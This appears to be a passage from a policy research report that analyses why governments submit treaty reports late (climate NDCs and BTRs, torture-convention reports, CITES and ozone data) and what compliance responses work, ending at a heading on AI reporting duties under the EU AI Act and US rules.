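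Krommendijk chose these countries because recommendations seemed most likely to work there. All three are wealthy democracies with independent courts and a reputation for taking international law seriously. Even if the committees have little influence in these countries, they may have more elsewhere, because such countries have the least room to improve. A recommendation to the Netherlands might concern the details of an integration policy, whereas one to a country with widespread police torture could affect thousands of prisoners.

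The two bodies of research also measure different things. Krommendijk credits the process only when a particular recommendation led to a particular measure, so a slow change in attitudes among judges or officials would not count. Creamer and Simmons measure the overall change in rights, which could reflect that kind of influence but also other causes. So reporting could do some good on average even if most recommendations achieve nothing. Krommendijk's result deserves more weight for established democracies, because it comes from tracing what officials did. The statistical studies are the better guide for other countries, though it is safer to assume that the true effect is smaller than the one they found.

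In both accounts, people inside the country play the decisive role. A pro forma report therefore does more harm under Resolution 1540 or the Biological Weapons Convention than under a human rights treaty. A human rights committee still holds a public hearing after receiving a thin report, and campaigners can use it to supply what the government left out. The other two processes have no such hearing, so much of what others learn from them comes from the government's report.

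## Surveys, case histories and statistics on why states are late

Governments that miss a reporting deadline usually cite a shortage of money, data or staff. These shortages are real in many countries, but they cannot explain why the European Union and China submitted their 2025 climate plans almost nine months late. Statistics on torture reports show no clear link between a country's income and whether it reports. Political disputes and the lack of any penalty for delay better explain why rich and large states are late.

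### What the two main theories predict

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments mostly mean to keep their treaty promises. They wrote that governments usually fail because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or the change takes longer than expected. If so, late states need clearer rules and practical help more than punishment.

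The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is generally high, but said this is only because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They argued that where a treaty requires a burdensome change, governments need to expect a penalty for breaking it.

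Both arguments are mainly about the substance of treaties, so they need some adapting to fit a duty only to submit a document. Ambiguity should matter little, since it is clear whether a report arrived by 31 December. Capacity could matter a great deal, and so could time if governments need a few reporting rounds to learn the routine.

The willingness theory of Downs and his co-authors is compatible with late submissions, even though sending a document takes little effort. A government may be reluctant to submit because of what the document contains. A climate plan commits it to a target, and an honest report on torture admits abuses. Even a document that is easy to submit may be late if lateness has no consequences. An official with ten tasks, nine of which bring a reprimand if they are late, will leave the tenth until last.

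| | If capacity explains lateness | If willingness explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Late states | Mostly poor or small | Rich and poor alike |
| Late documents | Those that need the most data and technical staff | Those that contain new commitments or admissions |
| Effect of practice and outside help | States become more punctual | Little change |
| Effect of owing more reports | States become less punctual | Little change |

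The counts of climate submissions suggest that which documents are late depends more on states' willingness than on their ability to supply data. Parties were far more punctual with the biennial transparency report (BTR) than with the climate plan (NDC), even though the NDC needs much less data.

Creamer and Simmons found that the average delay of torture reports grew between 1988 and 2011, although governments became better at sending the reports due after their first. The average can rise when states submit long-overdue reports, because a report that is 15 years late only enters the calculation once it arrives.

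### The reasons governments gave

By July 2025, the Paris compliance committee had received replies about missing NDCs from 23 of the parties it had notified. The UNFCCC annual report records further replies "on behalf of 63 Parties" by early October, which suggests that one letter covered several governments, most likely the EU's members. The committee received fewer replies about BTRs, with six by July and seven more by October.

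The committee's October list of the difficulties that parties raised is longer than its July list:

- **Money:** funding was insufficient, late or uncertain, and the institutions that support the work were slow to respond or changed their rules.
- **Technical problems:** countries had no working emissions inventory, had gaps in their data or lacked people who could model future emissions.
- **Institutions:** ministries did not coordinate, governments and staff changed, public consultation and internal approval took a long time, and hiring or procurement ran late.
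- **Other causes:** parties cited political instability, armed conflict, illegal occupation, genocide and possible events beyond their control.

The committee did not publish how many parties gave each reason, so the list shows the range of explanations but not which were common. It also combines the reasons for the two documents. A missing emissions inventory is a serious obstacle to preparing a BTR, but a government can set a rough climate target without an inventory.

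A government that has been promised funds can still have a fair complaint about money, because the grant may reach the ministry after the deadline. Of the four parties that discussed their difficulties with the committee in October 2025, some had received support and others said it was not enough.

Several of the institutional reasons explain why a plan takes long to prepare, but not why it is late. Governments have known about the five-year cycle since 2015. If public consultation and cabinet approval take a year, officials can start a year earlier. War and the sudden fall of a government are better excuses, because nobody can schedule around them and outsiders can easily check whether they happened.

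### Silence and missed promises

Many parties never gave an explanation. The figures below come from the UNFCCC annual report and the reports on the committee's March and July 2026 meetings.

| Date | Parties without a new NDC | Parties that had never replied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | more than 45 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 28 |
| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 12 |

The last column may include a few parties that owed only a BTR. If these are excluded, about 85 of the 130 parties without an NDC in October had replied and about 45 had not. By March, roughly 27 of the first group and 28 of the second still had no NDC. About two thirds of the parties that replied had submitted within six months, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that did not reply.

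Part of that gap probably comes from the EU. If its joint reply and joint plan account for 28 of the parties that replied and then submitted, the submission rate among the other parties that replied falls to just over half. Failure to reply was still a warning sign, but it does not show the cause, because a ministry with two climate officials and a large one that did not care might both leave a letter unanswered.

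Parties did not always follow through on their replies. In July 2026 the committee decided to write again to parties that had given a date for their NDC or BTR and then missed it. Another party had asked for a consultation but did not confirm that it would attend.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in early 2025. Climate Home News' *UN gives countries more time to submit “quality” climate plans for 2035* (February 2025) reported that more than 170 countries had told the UN they intended to submit an NDC that year. By late March 2026 only 140 had done so, including the United States, so at least 30 had missed their own target as well as the official one. These missed promises are a good reason not to treat a government's own account as a forecast, though they do not prove bad faith, since an overstretched ministry would also tend to misjudge how long its work will take.

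### The pandemic and the summit hosts

Some explanations for late submissions are specific enough to check. When the 2025 deadline passed, David Waskow of the World Resources Institute attributed the delays partly to Covid-19, which had pushed back the previous round by a year and left countries only four years to prepare new plans (Frost, *‘Weak plans mean a bleak future’*, Euronews).

Only five countries met the February 2020 deadline. The pandemic disrupted that year, but it cannot have caused the other countries to miss the deadline, because the World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. Frost gives a total of 48 submissions by the end of 2020, with most of the others arriving by the November 2021 conference.

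A shorter interval is also a poor explanation for differences between countries in 2025. Britain and the EU both submitted their previous plans in December 2020, so they had the same four years. Britain met the next deadline and the EU missed it by almost nine months.

Waskow's other explanation was that smaller developing countries also had to write BTRs and were due to produce national adaptation plans in 2025. This is a version of reporting fatigue, and it is more plausible, though the BTR deadline was optional for the poorest countries and small island states.

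Azerbaijan hosted the COP29 climate conference in November 2024 and had promised an ambitious plan by then, but it had still not submitted one in February 2025. A conference spokesperson told Climate Home News that the country was working hard on the plan while devoting significant resources to the summit. The hosts before and after it, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil, both met the February deadline, but neither had to finish a plan within three months of running a conference. Azerbaijan's excuse for missing that deadline is therefore reasonable, although it knew both dates when it made its promise.

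### Large economies

The G20 is a good test of the capacity theory, because its members have large civil services and most have long experience of climate diplomacy. By the end of September 2025, the EU and nine other G20 members had not submitted an NDC, according to an analysis by the campaign coalition Climate Action Network in Scoop's *COP30*. The nine were China, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina. Together with the EU, they produced half of the world's emissions.

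Counting the EU once, the G20 has 17 members that submit NDCs, and NDCs were missing from 10 of them (59 per cent). They were also missing from 94 of the 151 other submitters (62 per cent). If lack of capacity were the main cause of lateness, the G20 should have done much better.

**European Union.** The EU submitted its NDC late for political reasons. It had a new Commission after the 2024 European elections, and by February 2025 observers did not expect its plan until later in the year. Governments also disagreed on the 2040 target, from which the EU derives its NDC. Environment ministers were due to vote on that target on 18 September 2025, but Climate Home News reported that month that France wanted national leaders to discuss it first. The EU submitted its NDC in early November, settling for a range of emissions cuts of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent by 2035.

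The range shows how closely the delay was tied to the dispute. The EU already had targets of 55 per cent for 2030 and net zero for 2050, and the Commission had proposed 90 per cent for 2040. A straight line from the 2030 target to the 2040 proposal passes through 72.5 per cent in 2035, while a line from the 2030 target to net zero (100 per cent) in 2050 passes through 66.25 per cent. Only the upper figure depends on the 2040 proposal being adopted. Officials could have calculated both figures in minutes, so more staff would not have made the plan any earlier.

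China seems to have chosen to submit its NDC late. In February 2025 observers expected the plan later in the year. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US think tank, suggested that month that most leaders would be too preoccupied with President Trump to think about climate plans until later. China then indicated that it would announce its targets in the autumn. It announced them in late September and formally submitted its NDC in early November.

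The lack of any penalty explains China's delay more easily than the simplest version of the willingness theory, in which governments put off demanding commitments. Climate Action Tracker judged that existing policies already put China on course for its new target, so the commitment required little extra effort. Without a penalty, China could wait to see what the United States and the EU did.

**India.** In February, India was also expected to be late, and it had still not submitted by early October, almost eight months after the deadline. E3G argues that the EU's hesitation contributed to a "cascade of delays" that included China and India.

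The timing supports this only in part. In February, well before the EU's dispute over the September vote, observers already expected all three to be late. It is unclear from the dates alone whether India and China were reacting to earlier signs of trouble in Europe or each following its own timetable.

### Who reports on torture

Case histories can show what delayed a particular government, but not whether the same cause matters in general. Creamer and Simmons' 2015 study of the Convention against Torture is the most useful source on the general question because it compares many states at once.

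From 1988 to January 2012, states owed 506 reports under the treaty and the committee received 313. Only 19, about 4 per cent of those owed, arrived by their due date. Another 107 arrived within a year of it, and 65 were more than five years late. Sweden submitted the first report in 1988, two days early.

Creamer and Simmons used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a state changes the odds that it submitted a report, holding the others constant. The odds are the chance that it did divided by the chance that it did not, so a 75 per cent chance gives odds of 3. Their main analysis covers 364 observations and allows for differences between years. The table gives the range across the three versions they ran. The ten-point and income rows rescale their coefficients, and the last column converts the coefficients into odds.

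| Characteristic of the state | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds of submitting multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Has a national human rights institution | 1.07 (0.42) to 1.27 (0.44) | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Lets individuals complain to the committee | 1.39 (0.53) to 1.57 (0.54) | 4.0 to 4.8 |
| Ten points more reporting in its region | 0.56 (0.10) to 0.58 (0.10) | about 1.8 |
| Became more democratic in the past two years | −1.98 (0.82), one version only | 0.14 |
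| Has twice the income per head | −0.03 (0.12) to 0.04 (0.12) | 0.97 to 1.04 |
| Has ratified one more human rights treaty | −0.11 (0.09) to −0.09 (0.09) | 0.90 to 0.92 |

The first four effects are statistically significant and the last two are not. A state with a 50 per cent chance of reporting would have about a 75 per cent chance if it had a national human rights institution, an independent public body that promotes human rights and often helps with reports.

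This could reflect either capacity or willingness, and Creamer and Simmons accept that they cannot separate the two. Such a body has expertise that ministries may lack, but a government that creates one probably also cares more about human rights. Allowing individuals to complain is a better sign of willingness, because it brings the government no extra staff. Its estimated effect is larger, although the two estimates are too imprecise to rank with confidence.

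The estimated effect of income is close to zero, but the margin of error for each doubling of income runs from a 17 per cent fall in the odds to a 31 per cent rise. A rich country may have 32 times the income of a poor one, which is five doublings, so wealth could still have quite a large effect. Some of that effect could also come through the human rights institutions that richer states can afford.

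States with frequent torture were also about as likely to report as those with none on record. Having something to hide does not seem to keep governments from reporting, though they can leave the worst out of their reports.

The finding on political change supports one of the reasons on the Paris committee's list. A state that had recently become more democratic was much less likely to report, perhaps because its new government had more urgent work. Creamer and Simmons estimate an even larger effect in the first year after such a change, but that estimate depends on roughly 17 cases and is too extreme to take literally. These results do not show that an ordinary election has the same effect.

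Regional influence fits neither theory well. Governments may copy their neighbours or feel embarrassed to be the only one that has not reported. That would make E3G's cascade more plausible, although the EU, China and India are not in the same region. The effect could also come from something that countries in a region share, such as a regional human rights court. The regression does not control for fixed differences between regions, and European states reported most reliably and those in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa least.

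A more serious limitation is that the regression does not measure punctuality. It counts a report that arrived ten years late as submitted, the same as Sweden's. The results show only that states with human rights institutions are more likely to report at all, but Creamer and Simmons write in their conclusion that such institutions are associated with reporting on time. Punctuality would have been difficult to analyse reliably anyway, because only 19 reports were on time in more than two decades.

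Other statistical work is less directly relevant. Creamer and Simmons cite LeBlanc, Huibregtse and Meister (2010) as finding that the torture treaty had the worst reporting record of four specialised treaties. This would fit the willingness theory, because torture is the most sensitive subject of the four, but by the end of 2017 the racial discrimination treaty had a larger share of parties with a report missing. Stinnett and colleagues' *Complying by Denying* (2011), on Resolution 1540, examines why states adopt export controls rather than when they report.

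Governments seem to believe that capacity matters. Sarkin reports in *The Tensions that Exist in the Creation of National Mechanisms* that more than fifty have recently set up standing bodies to prepare human rights reports and follow up the recommendations. Researchers could compare each country's lateness before and after it created its body, using countries without one as a control. They would need to watch for governments that set one up just as they decided to take reporting more seriously.

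### Whether owing more reports makes states later

Reporting fatigue is a narrower explanation for lateness than a lack of capacity. It means a state with the same money and staff would be more punctual if it owed fewer reports. A fair test must therefore compare states that owe different numbers of reports but are otherwise similar.

Creamer and Simmons came close to such a test by including the number of human rights treaties each state had ratified alongside its income, population and human rights institution. They estimated that each extra treaty lowered the odds of submitting a torture report by 8 to 10 per cent. If that estimate were right, fatigue would be a serious problem. Joining five more treaties would cut a state's chance of reporting from 64 per cent, the average in their data, to between 51 and 54 per cent.

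But the estimate is too imprecise to establish this. In the version with the largest effect, the margin of error runs from a 25 per cent fall in the odds per treaty to a 7 per cent rise. Creamer and Simmons had expected states with more treaties to report more because they are more involved in the human rights system. They described the lack of such an effect as consistent with "reporting fatigue", but it is also consistent with the number of treaties making no difference.

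Two features of the data could hide real fatigue. States that join many treaties tend to be more committed to human rights, which should make them more likely to report and so offset some of the effect of the extra work. The number of treaties a state has joined is also a rough measure of that work. It goes as high as 21, but only eleven UN human rights treaties and protocols require reports, so it must include some that add no reporting. It also leaves out reports on climate, weapons and other subjects that the same foreign ministry may have to coordinate.

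Many states must also cover torture in their reports on civil and political rights. Creamer and Simmons suggest that fatigue might therefore lead a busy government to send that report and skip the specialised one on torture. If so, the UN would lose less information than the number of missing torture reports suggests.

The climate figures do not show whether writing BTRs delayed NDCs. If it had, the states that reported on time should have been later with their pledges. Yet the least developed and small island states, few of which sent a BTR on time, were also slightly less punctual with their NDCs than the other parties. These states are poorer on average, which could explain both delays. Comparing individual countries within each group would be a better test, and the public registries make this possible.

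Human rights treaties offer an even better test, because each reporting period starts when the treaty enters into force for that state. Due dates therefore cluster in some years, largely by accident. Researchers could compare a year when a state has four reports due with a year when it has one, since its income and civil service would be much the same in both. If fatigue is real, the reports from the crowded year should be more overdue.

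## Before-and-after comparisons: what follows when treaty bodies respond

By July 2026 the Paris compliance committee had closed 149 of the 208 cases it opened in April 2025. Its letters seem to have prompted replies, but there is little sign that they led to the missing documents being submitted, more than half of which arrived in the months around the COP30 conference. Two older systems have a better record. Almost every government attends the UN's peer review of human rights, which takes place on a fixed date whether or not the state has sent a report. Almost every party to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer sends its yearly data, and poorer countries receive money to help them do so.

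### What the Paris committee can do

The committee has twelve members, each with an alternate. Before each meeting, the secretariat tells them which documents have arrived. If a required one is missing, the committee can open a case without the party's consent, which it cannot do when a report is merely poor. The secretariat then writes to the government's climate office to ask for an explanation and offer a consultation. Members discuss individual countries in closed session. When the document arrives, the committee closes the case and notifies the party.

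If a party submits nothing, the committee's rules allow five measures. The committee can discuss the difficulties with the party, help it approach sources of money and expertise, make recommendations, propose an action plan, or issue a finding of fact. The finding of fact is the strongest measure, but it only states formally that the party has not submitted. In July 2026, members were still discussing how to use these measures. The committee cannot extend a deadline, as it reminded parties in 2025.

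Its most intensive help so far has been consultations with four parties in October 2025, held by video because it had no money to meet them in person. One of the four had submitted its climate plan (NDC) by March 2026, and the other three still had cases open in July. By comparison, 58 per cent of all 130 parties without an NDC in October had submitted one by March. The consultations probably did not cause the lower rate among the four, since parties that ask for help are likely to be the ones in most difficulty, but there is no visible evidence that they helped.

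### One case from notice to closure

The committee does not name the parties in its cases, but readers can follow one of them, the party whose NDC had expired, through the committee's reports. The NDC was still current in July 2025, so it probably expired at the end of that year. The committee opened the case in March 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). It closed the case within 15 weeks, once the party had submitted a new NDC, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026).

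The same party must also have been among the 171 that received a notice in 2025 for not sending a new NDC. It went almost a year without acting on its first notice, then acted within 15 weeks of its second. Perhaps the second notice was more effective because it concerned a gap and not just a delay. But the government may have been about to finish its plan anyway, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

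### Whether the letters raised submissions

C2ES argues that the committee "has increased compliance significantly" and credits it with aiding 106 NDCs. The committee's own count of closed NDC cases is higher, at 126. The table excludes the separate case of the expired plan.

| Committee meeting | NDC cases closed since the last meeting | Progress report (BTR) cases closed | All cases still open |
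|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | none | none | 208 |
| July 2025 | 8 | 4 | 196 |
| October 2025 | 33 | 5 | 158 |
| March 2026 | 75 | 13 | 70 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 1 | 59 |

A closed case shows only that the document arrived. If the committee's letters made a difference, submissions should have come faster after the letters than before.

Late submissions came more slowly after the committee's April 2025 meeting than before it. In the 53 days between the NDC deadline and the meeting, when the committee had not yet written to anyone, six parties submitted late NDCs, or 3.4 a month. In the 15 weeks after the meeting, eight did, or 2.3 a month. For BTRs the pace fell from 3.6 a month to 1.2. The letters are unlikely to have discouraged submissions. States that are only slightly late submit first, so the pace tends to fall over time, and that decline could hide a modest effect of the letters but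 not a large and immediate one.

The letters may have worked more slowly, because the committee gave parties until 22 September 2025 to respond. Submissions rose that summer, but the secretariat had also asked the same ministries for NDCs by September for its synthesis report, so the effects of the two requests cannot be separated using the counts.

BTRs allow a better test, because the committee opened BTR cases only against parties with a binding deadline. Least developed countries and small island states received no notice for a missing BTR, so they can serve as a rough comparison group. Each cell in the next table shows how many parties submitted a BTR during the period, out of those that had not done so by its start.

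| Period | Parties with a binding deadline | Least developed and small island states |
|---|---|---|
| January to 4 April 2025, before any letters | 11 of 48 (23%) | 1 of 62 (2%) |
| To 18 July 2025 | 4 of 37 (11%) | 2 of 61 (3%) |
| To 2 October 2025 | 5 of 33 (15%) | 1 of 59 (2%) |
| To 27 March 2026 | 13 of 28 (46%) | 9 of 58 (16%) |
| To 10 July 2026 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 2 of 49 (4%) |

The parties that received letters submitted at a higher rate, but they had also done so before the letters. Submissions from both groups then peaked in the same winter, though only one group had BTR cases open, so something that affected both must explain much of the rise. Possible causes include COP30 and a rule for BTRs that are a year late, which began to apply to these reports on 31 December 2025. The comparison is imperfect because many of the poorer and smaller states had received letters about their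 NDCs, which may also have reminded them of the BTR.

The 2026 figures help to separate the effect of the conference from that of the synthesis report. That year's synthesis had an August cut-off, so it gave governments no reason to hurry in November. Four new NDCs arrived in the nine days between the counts in the UNFCCC's two COP31 drafts, a pace of about 13 a month, compared with 3.5 a month since July. Four is a small number, but submissions also bunched around the conference in 2025.

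On this evidence, the conference did more than the letters to get countries to submit NDCs. Heads of government notice the deadline of an annual summit, and a minister who arrives without a plan has to explain why to journalists and other ministers. A letter goes to a climate official who may have no power to get the plan through cabinet.

### Silent states and the dispute over naming

The letters have a better record of getting replies. Between October 2025 and March 2026, after several general reminders, the committee heard from only one more party about its NDC and two about their BTRs. In March, 28 parties had still never replied. The committee decided to write to each of them, asking for information or a consultation before its July meeting and reminding them that it would take "appropriate measures".

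Over the next 15 weeks, 16 parties wrote about their NDCs and three about their BTRs, and the number of parties that had never answered fell to 12. No climate summit took place in this period to explain the change. But replying is easier than submitting, and parties submitted only ten NDCs and one required BTR in the same weeks.

Besides the individual letters, the possibility of being named put new pressure on parties. At the March meeting, members discussed naming any party that was still silent in July, but they disagreed and put off the decision. The committee published the fact that they had discussed this on 30 April. In July, members disagreed again. They invited the 12 remaining parties to a consultation in September and agreed to discuss then whether to name them in the annual report, depending on how the parties responded.

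The registry is public, so anyone can already work out which parties have no new NDC. Naming parties would reveal only which of them had not answered the committee. That could still matter in a country with a free press, where a government can blame a missing plan on a lack of funds but would find it harder to excuse a year of unanswered letters. However, the Paris Agreement requires the committee to be non-adversarial, and some governments that have not replied may be at war or barely functioning. They might see being named as a punishment and be less willing to talk.

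Human rights reporting provides only weak evidence that publicly naming late states gets them to report. The racial discrimination committee names every state with an overdue report, and the median state on its 2025 list was about 15 years late. But such a list includes only states that still have not reported despite the publicity. Others may have reported to stay off it, and the share of parties with an overdue report fell by about half after 2000.

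UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) for the September meeting lists the consultations with the silent parties and the draft annual report, where their names could appear. It is not clear whether the committee named them.

The committee could also tell governments about a problem that affects many parties without naming any of them. It has been looking for criteria to identify these "systemic" issues, and C2ES reports that members suggested counting parties that miss two NDC rounds in a row or comparing regions. Governments have asked the committee to recommend revisions to its procedures for adoption in November 2027, which will give them a chance to change its powers.

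### Lighter reports

A treaty body can ask states for less instead of pressing them harder. Under the ordinary human rights procedure, a state writes a full report, answers the committee's questions about it in writing, and then meets the committee in Geneva. Under the simplified procedure, the state writes only the answers, so it prepares one document instead of two and does not have to guess what the committee wants to know.

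The torture committee introduced the procedure in 2007, and most of the others later followed. Ten years on, the torture treaty's reporting record was no better than those of two treaties whose committees had used the procedure far less. At the end of 2017, 28 per cent of its parties had a periodic report missing, compared with 24 per cent under the treaty on discrimination against women and 26 per cent under the child rights treaty. This suggests that the procedure did not make states much more punctual, but torture is a more sensitive subject, so the rate might have been worse without the change. A fair comparison would look at states that accepted the procedure and similar states that declined it, before and after the change.

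A fall in the number of overdue reports would not show that the procedure works either, because it comes with new due dates, which can lower that number before any new reports are written.

Simplified reporting also moves work from the state to the committee, which has to write its questions without a new report to read. If the committee loses a session for lack of money, the questions go out late and the state's answers are due later. The procedure is still worthwhile for a small ministry because it removes unnecessary work, but it has not been shown to make states report more punctually.

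### Reviews that go ahead without a report

A state that fears its review can delay it by not reporting. To prevent this, the racial discrimination committee began in the early 1990s to review states whose reports were long overdue, and other committees followed. The committee tells the state the date of the review, and the state can still send a report or a delegation. If it sends neither, the committee relies on information from UN agencies and campaign groups and still publishes its conclusions.

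Supporters of this method have cases like Bangladesh in mind. Its first report on torture was due in 1999. The torture committee scheduled a review for the summer of 2019, and the report arrived that July, about a week before the hearing.

The Human Rights Committee reviewed The Gambia without a report in 2002 and again in 2018. The government sent no one in 2002, but in 2018 a delegation came and answered questions. A long-serving president had lost power between the two reviews, which probably explains the change better than anything the committee did.

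These cases cannot show how often warnings succeed. Neither could a list of all reviews held without a report, because it would leave out the states that reported after a warning and so had an ordinary review. Calculating a success rate would require recording, for every state warned, whether it reported before the hearing. It would also require a comparison group of equally late states that received no warning, because committees may choose to warn the states they think most likely to respond.

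The bigger problem is that, with more than 300 reports waiting in 2025, each hearing for a state that has not reported delays one for a state that has. Governments know about the queue, so such a warning worries them less than it did. The eight-year calendar that the committee chairs want would help, because every state would have a review date years in advance and no committee would have to single out a state.

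The Paris Agreement has a mild version of the same idea. Parties must take part in a session at which other governments question them about their progress. If a party's BTR is more than 12 months late, the secretariat still arranges for that party to attend at the next opportunity. By July 2026 only 49 parties had taken part. Another 37 were due to do so in November, which would have made 86, but the total in the later COP31 draft was 80.

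Each session covers about 37 parties, and only one more session remains before the second round begins in late 2027, so more than 70 parties will not have had their first turn by then. Missing the BTR deadline therefore does not yet lead to prompt public questioning, and there has been little chance to see whether the rule works.

### A fixed date before other governments

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN members examine every member's human rights record about once every four and a half years. The UN Human Rights Council sets the calendar and reviews 42 states a year. Each review draws on a national report, a summary of UN bodies' findings, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and others. The session lasts three and a half hours, and any government can ask questions and make recommendations.

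Every UN member took part in each of the first three rounds of review, between 2008 and 2022. Israel missed its date in January 2013 but attended that October. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025, and the Council postponed it to the following year. By contrast, 83 per cent of states had at least one treaty report missing at the end of 2017, even though the same governments, and usually the same ministries, prepared both the treaty reports and the national reports for the reviews.

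The fixed date is an obvious reason for the difference. Withholding a report does not delay the session, which goes ahead with the other two documents. The state only loses the chance to put its own case first. Diplomats also notice when a state is absent from the session, whereas hardly anyone notices a missing report.

But the review also requires much less of states. A state prepares one short report every four and a half years, while it could have eight treaty reports due in that time. It can decline any recommendation, and friendly governments often use their speaking time for praise. The comparison also makes the peer review look somewhat better than it is, because attending is not the same as reporting. The peer review is still the best evidence that nearly all governments will keep to a schedule, including those that ignore their treaty deadlines for decades.

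The American absence shows a weakness that was not visible in the early rounds. Governments attend partly because all the others do, and none wants to be the only one missing. If a few large states stay away without consequences, smaller ones may find it easier to do the same.

### Losing the right to trade

Each party to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, must send figures on its wildlife trade by 31 October of the following year. If a party sends none for three years in a row and gives no good reason, the convention's standing committee can recommend that all other parties stop trading with it in every species the treaty covers. The suspension ends when the party catches up on its reports.

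If a party stopped reporting, starting with its 2021 figures due in October 2022, it could be suspended no earlier than October 2024, when it would miss its third deadline. This two-year delay gives the secretariat time to send warnings, and a government that reports after a warning is not suspended. The number of suspensions therefore understates the rule's effect, for the same reason that a list of reviews without reports does.

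CITES also requires a periodic report on laws and enforcement, but missing that report does not lead to the same suspension. Parties have long been much slower to send it than the trade figures. The same offices deal with the same secretariat over both, so the threat of suspension is a likely cause of the difference. Another possible cause is that trade figures come straight from permits officials have already issued, while the other report requires answering a long questionnaire.

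The threat of suspension also depends on how much legal wildlife trade a country has to lose. A country that exports orchids or crocodile skins will hear from its traders within days of a suspension, but one with almost no such trade can ignore it for years. The cost falls on exporters, who were not responsible for submitting the report.

The Kyoto Protocol used a similar sanction for poor reporting. In April 2008 its compliance committee found that Greece's system for compiling its emissions inventory did not meet the rules and suspended its right to trade emissions. Greece repaired the system and regained the right that November. The seven months this took is quick by the standards of the Paris committee, although Greece was fairly rich and had a specific fault to fix.

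### Money and a procedure behind the ozone data

The Montreal Protocol requires each party to report its production, imports and exports of ozone-damaging chemicals by 30 September of the following year. In the early 1990s, many parties sent incomplete data or none. In recent years, nearly all of the roughly 200 parties have reported, and in some years all of them have.

Several things changed between those two periods. In 1990 governments created a fund to help developing countries give up the chemicals, and it later paid for small ozone offices in most of them, whose job includes collecting and sending the data. Governments also set up a non-compliance procedure, in which a committee of ten parties examines missing data and asks the government for an explanation. The annual meeting of all the parties then names those that have not reported and urges them to do so. The parties can also issue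 formal cautions or suspend a country's rights under the treaty, and a developing country that does not supply its basic data can lose access to the fund.

The money and the procedure arrived at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the rise in reporting which mattered more. The reporting is also unusually easy. A country needs figures only for a short list of chemicals that a few companies make or import, and more of the entries become zero as it phases them out, whereas a biennial transparency report (BTR) covers the emissions of an entire economy.

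The Montreal Protocol is the strongest case of a treaty that went from patchy to almost complete reporting. In poor countries, money from its Multilateral Fund probably did more to improve reporting than any threat, since an official whose salary depends on the ozone programme has the time and a personal reason to send the form. Rich countries get nothing from the fund, so their reporting more likely improved because of the non-compliance procedure and the simplicity of the data.

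Funding alone has worked less well. International funds also paid for developing countries' BTRs, yet many were late or never submitted. The ozone fund supports a permanent office, while climate funding has often come as a grant for a single report, and the team disbands afterward.

### The case against penalties

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol is good evidence that a government will leave a treaty to escape a large bill for missing its target. When Canada announced the withdrawal in December 2011, its environment minister said that staying would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mainly on emissions credits. By leaving, Canada avoided the consequences of missing its target. The usual objection to penalizing late reports is that states would leave, but Canada's case is much weaker evidence for that if the penalty is small, because a state can avoid it by sending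 the report.

A lack of penalties does not keep states in a treaty either. The United States left the Paris Agreement even though the compliance committee could not have punished it. CITES and the Montreal Protocol have kept nearly all their members despite their sanctions, partly because both restrict trade with outsiders, so a state that left to escape a suspension would still face trade barriers. Climate and human rights treaties have no comparable deterrent to leaving, so copying the CITES rule into one would be riskier than the rule's record suggests.

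Penalties are credible only when most members already comply, as they do under CITES. No committee could have penalised the nearly nine tenths of Paris parties that had no new NDC in April 2025, and those parties would have had the votes to block any attempt. When most states miss a duty, the first step has to be something other than penalties, such as tying the deadline to a meeting that ministers attend.

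Penalties for missing reports would also punish the wrong states. Most rich countries had submitted by July 2026, so a fine or suspension at that point would have fallen mainly on governments that were short of staff or money, or at war.

Conditions on a benefit avoid some of these difficulties. The Paris rules already require a country that wants to trade emissions reductions to have a current NDC and to have provided its latest required inventory. No one accuses a country that falls short, and it can regain access by submitting what is missing. The condition affects only countries that want to trade, but it did not require giving the compliance committee a power to punish.

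Any such condition invites pro forma submissions if a government can satisfy it just by submitting a document. CITES is partly protected because one country's recorded exports should match another's recorded imports, so comparing them can reveal false figures. An NDC has no counterpart to check it against, so a government at risk of losing money or market access could meet the condition with two pages repeating its old target.

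## First results from AI reporting duties on governments

Governments have missed most of the AI deadlines that outsiders can check. Under the European Union's AI Act, the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise AI. At most six did so on time, and nine had done so by June 2026. In the United States, only 5 of 41 federal agencies had published their plans for regulating AI by late 2022, more than a year and a half after the due date.

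| Duty | Status | Applies to | First due date | On time | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: list the bodies that protect fundamental rights | Binding | 27 states | 2 November 2024 | not clear | 27 (June 2026) |
| EU: name the authorities that supervise AI | Binding | 27 states | 2 August 2025 | at most 6 | 9 (June 2026) |
| EU: report on those authorities' resources | Binding | 27 states | 2 August 2025, then every two years | not clear | not clear |
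| UNESCO: report on AI ethics measures | Reporting is binding, the measures are not | 194 states | 2025, then every four years | not clear | not clear |
| Council of Europe: report on carrying out its AI convention | Binding | states that ratify | two years after joining | none due yet | none due yet |
| US: plans for regulating AI | Binding within the government | 41 agencies | 17 May 2021 | at most 5 | 5 (late 2022) |
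| US: inventories of AI uses | Binding | most federal agencies | yearly | not clear | 37 agencies (December 2024) |
| US: AI strategies | Binding within the government | 24 large agencies | 30 September 2025 | not clear | not clear |

The EU's requirement that member states name a regulator is the only duty here with enough public detail to estimate how punctual states were. But it covers one deadline in one region, and naming a regulator usually takes a new law, which is more work than writing a report. A low on-time rate is therefore better evidence about duties that need a political decision than about reporting in general.

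### What the AI Act requires of states

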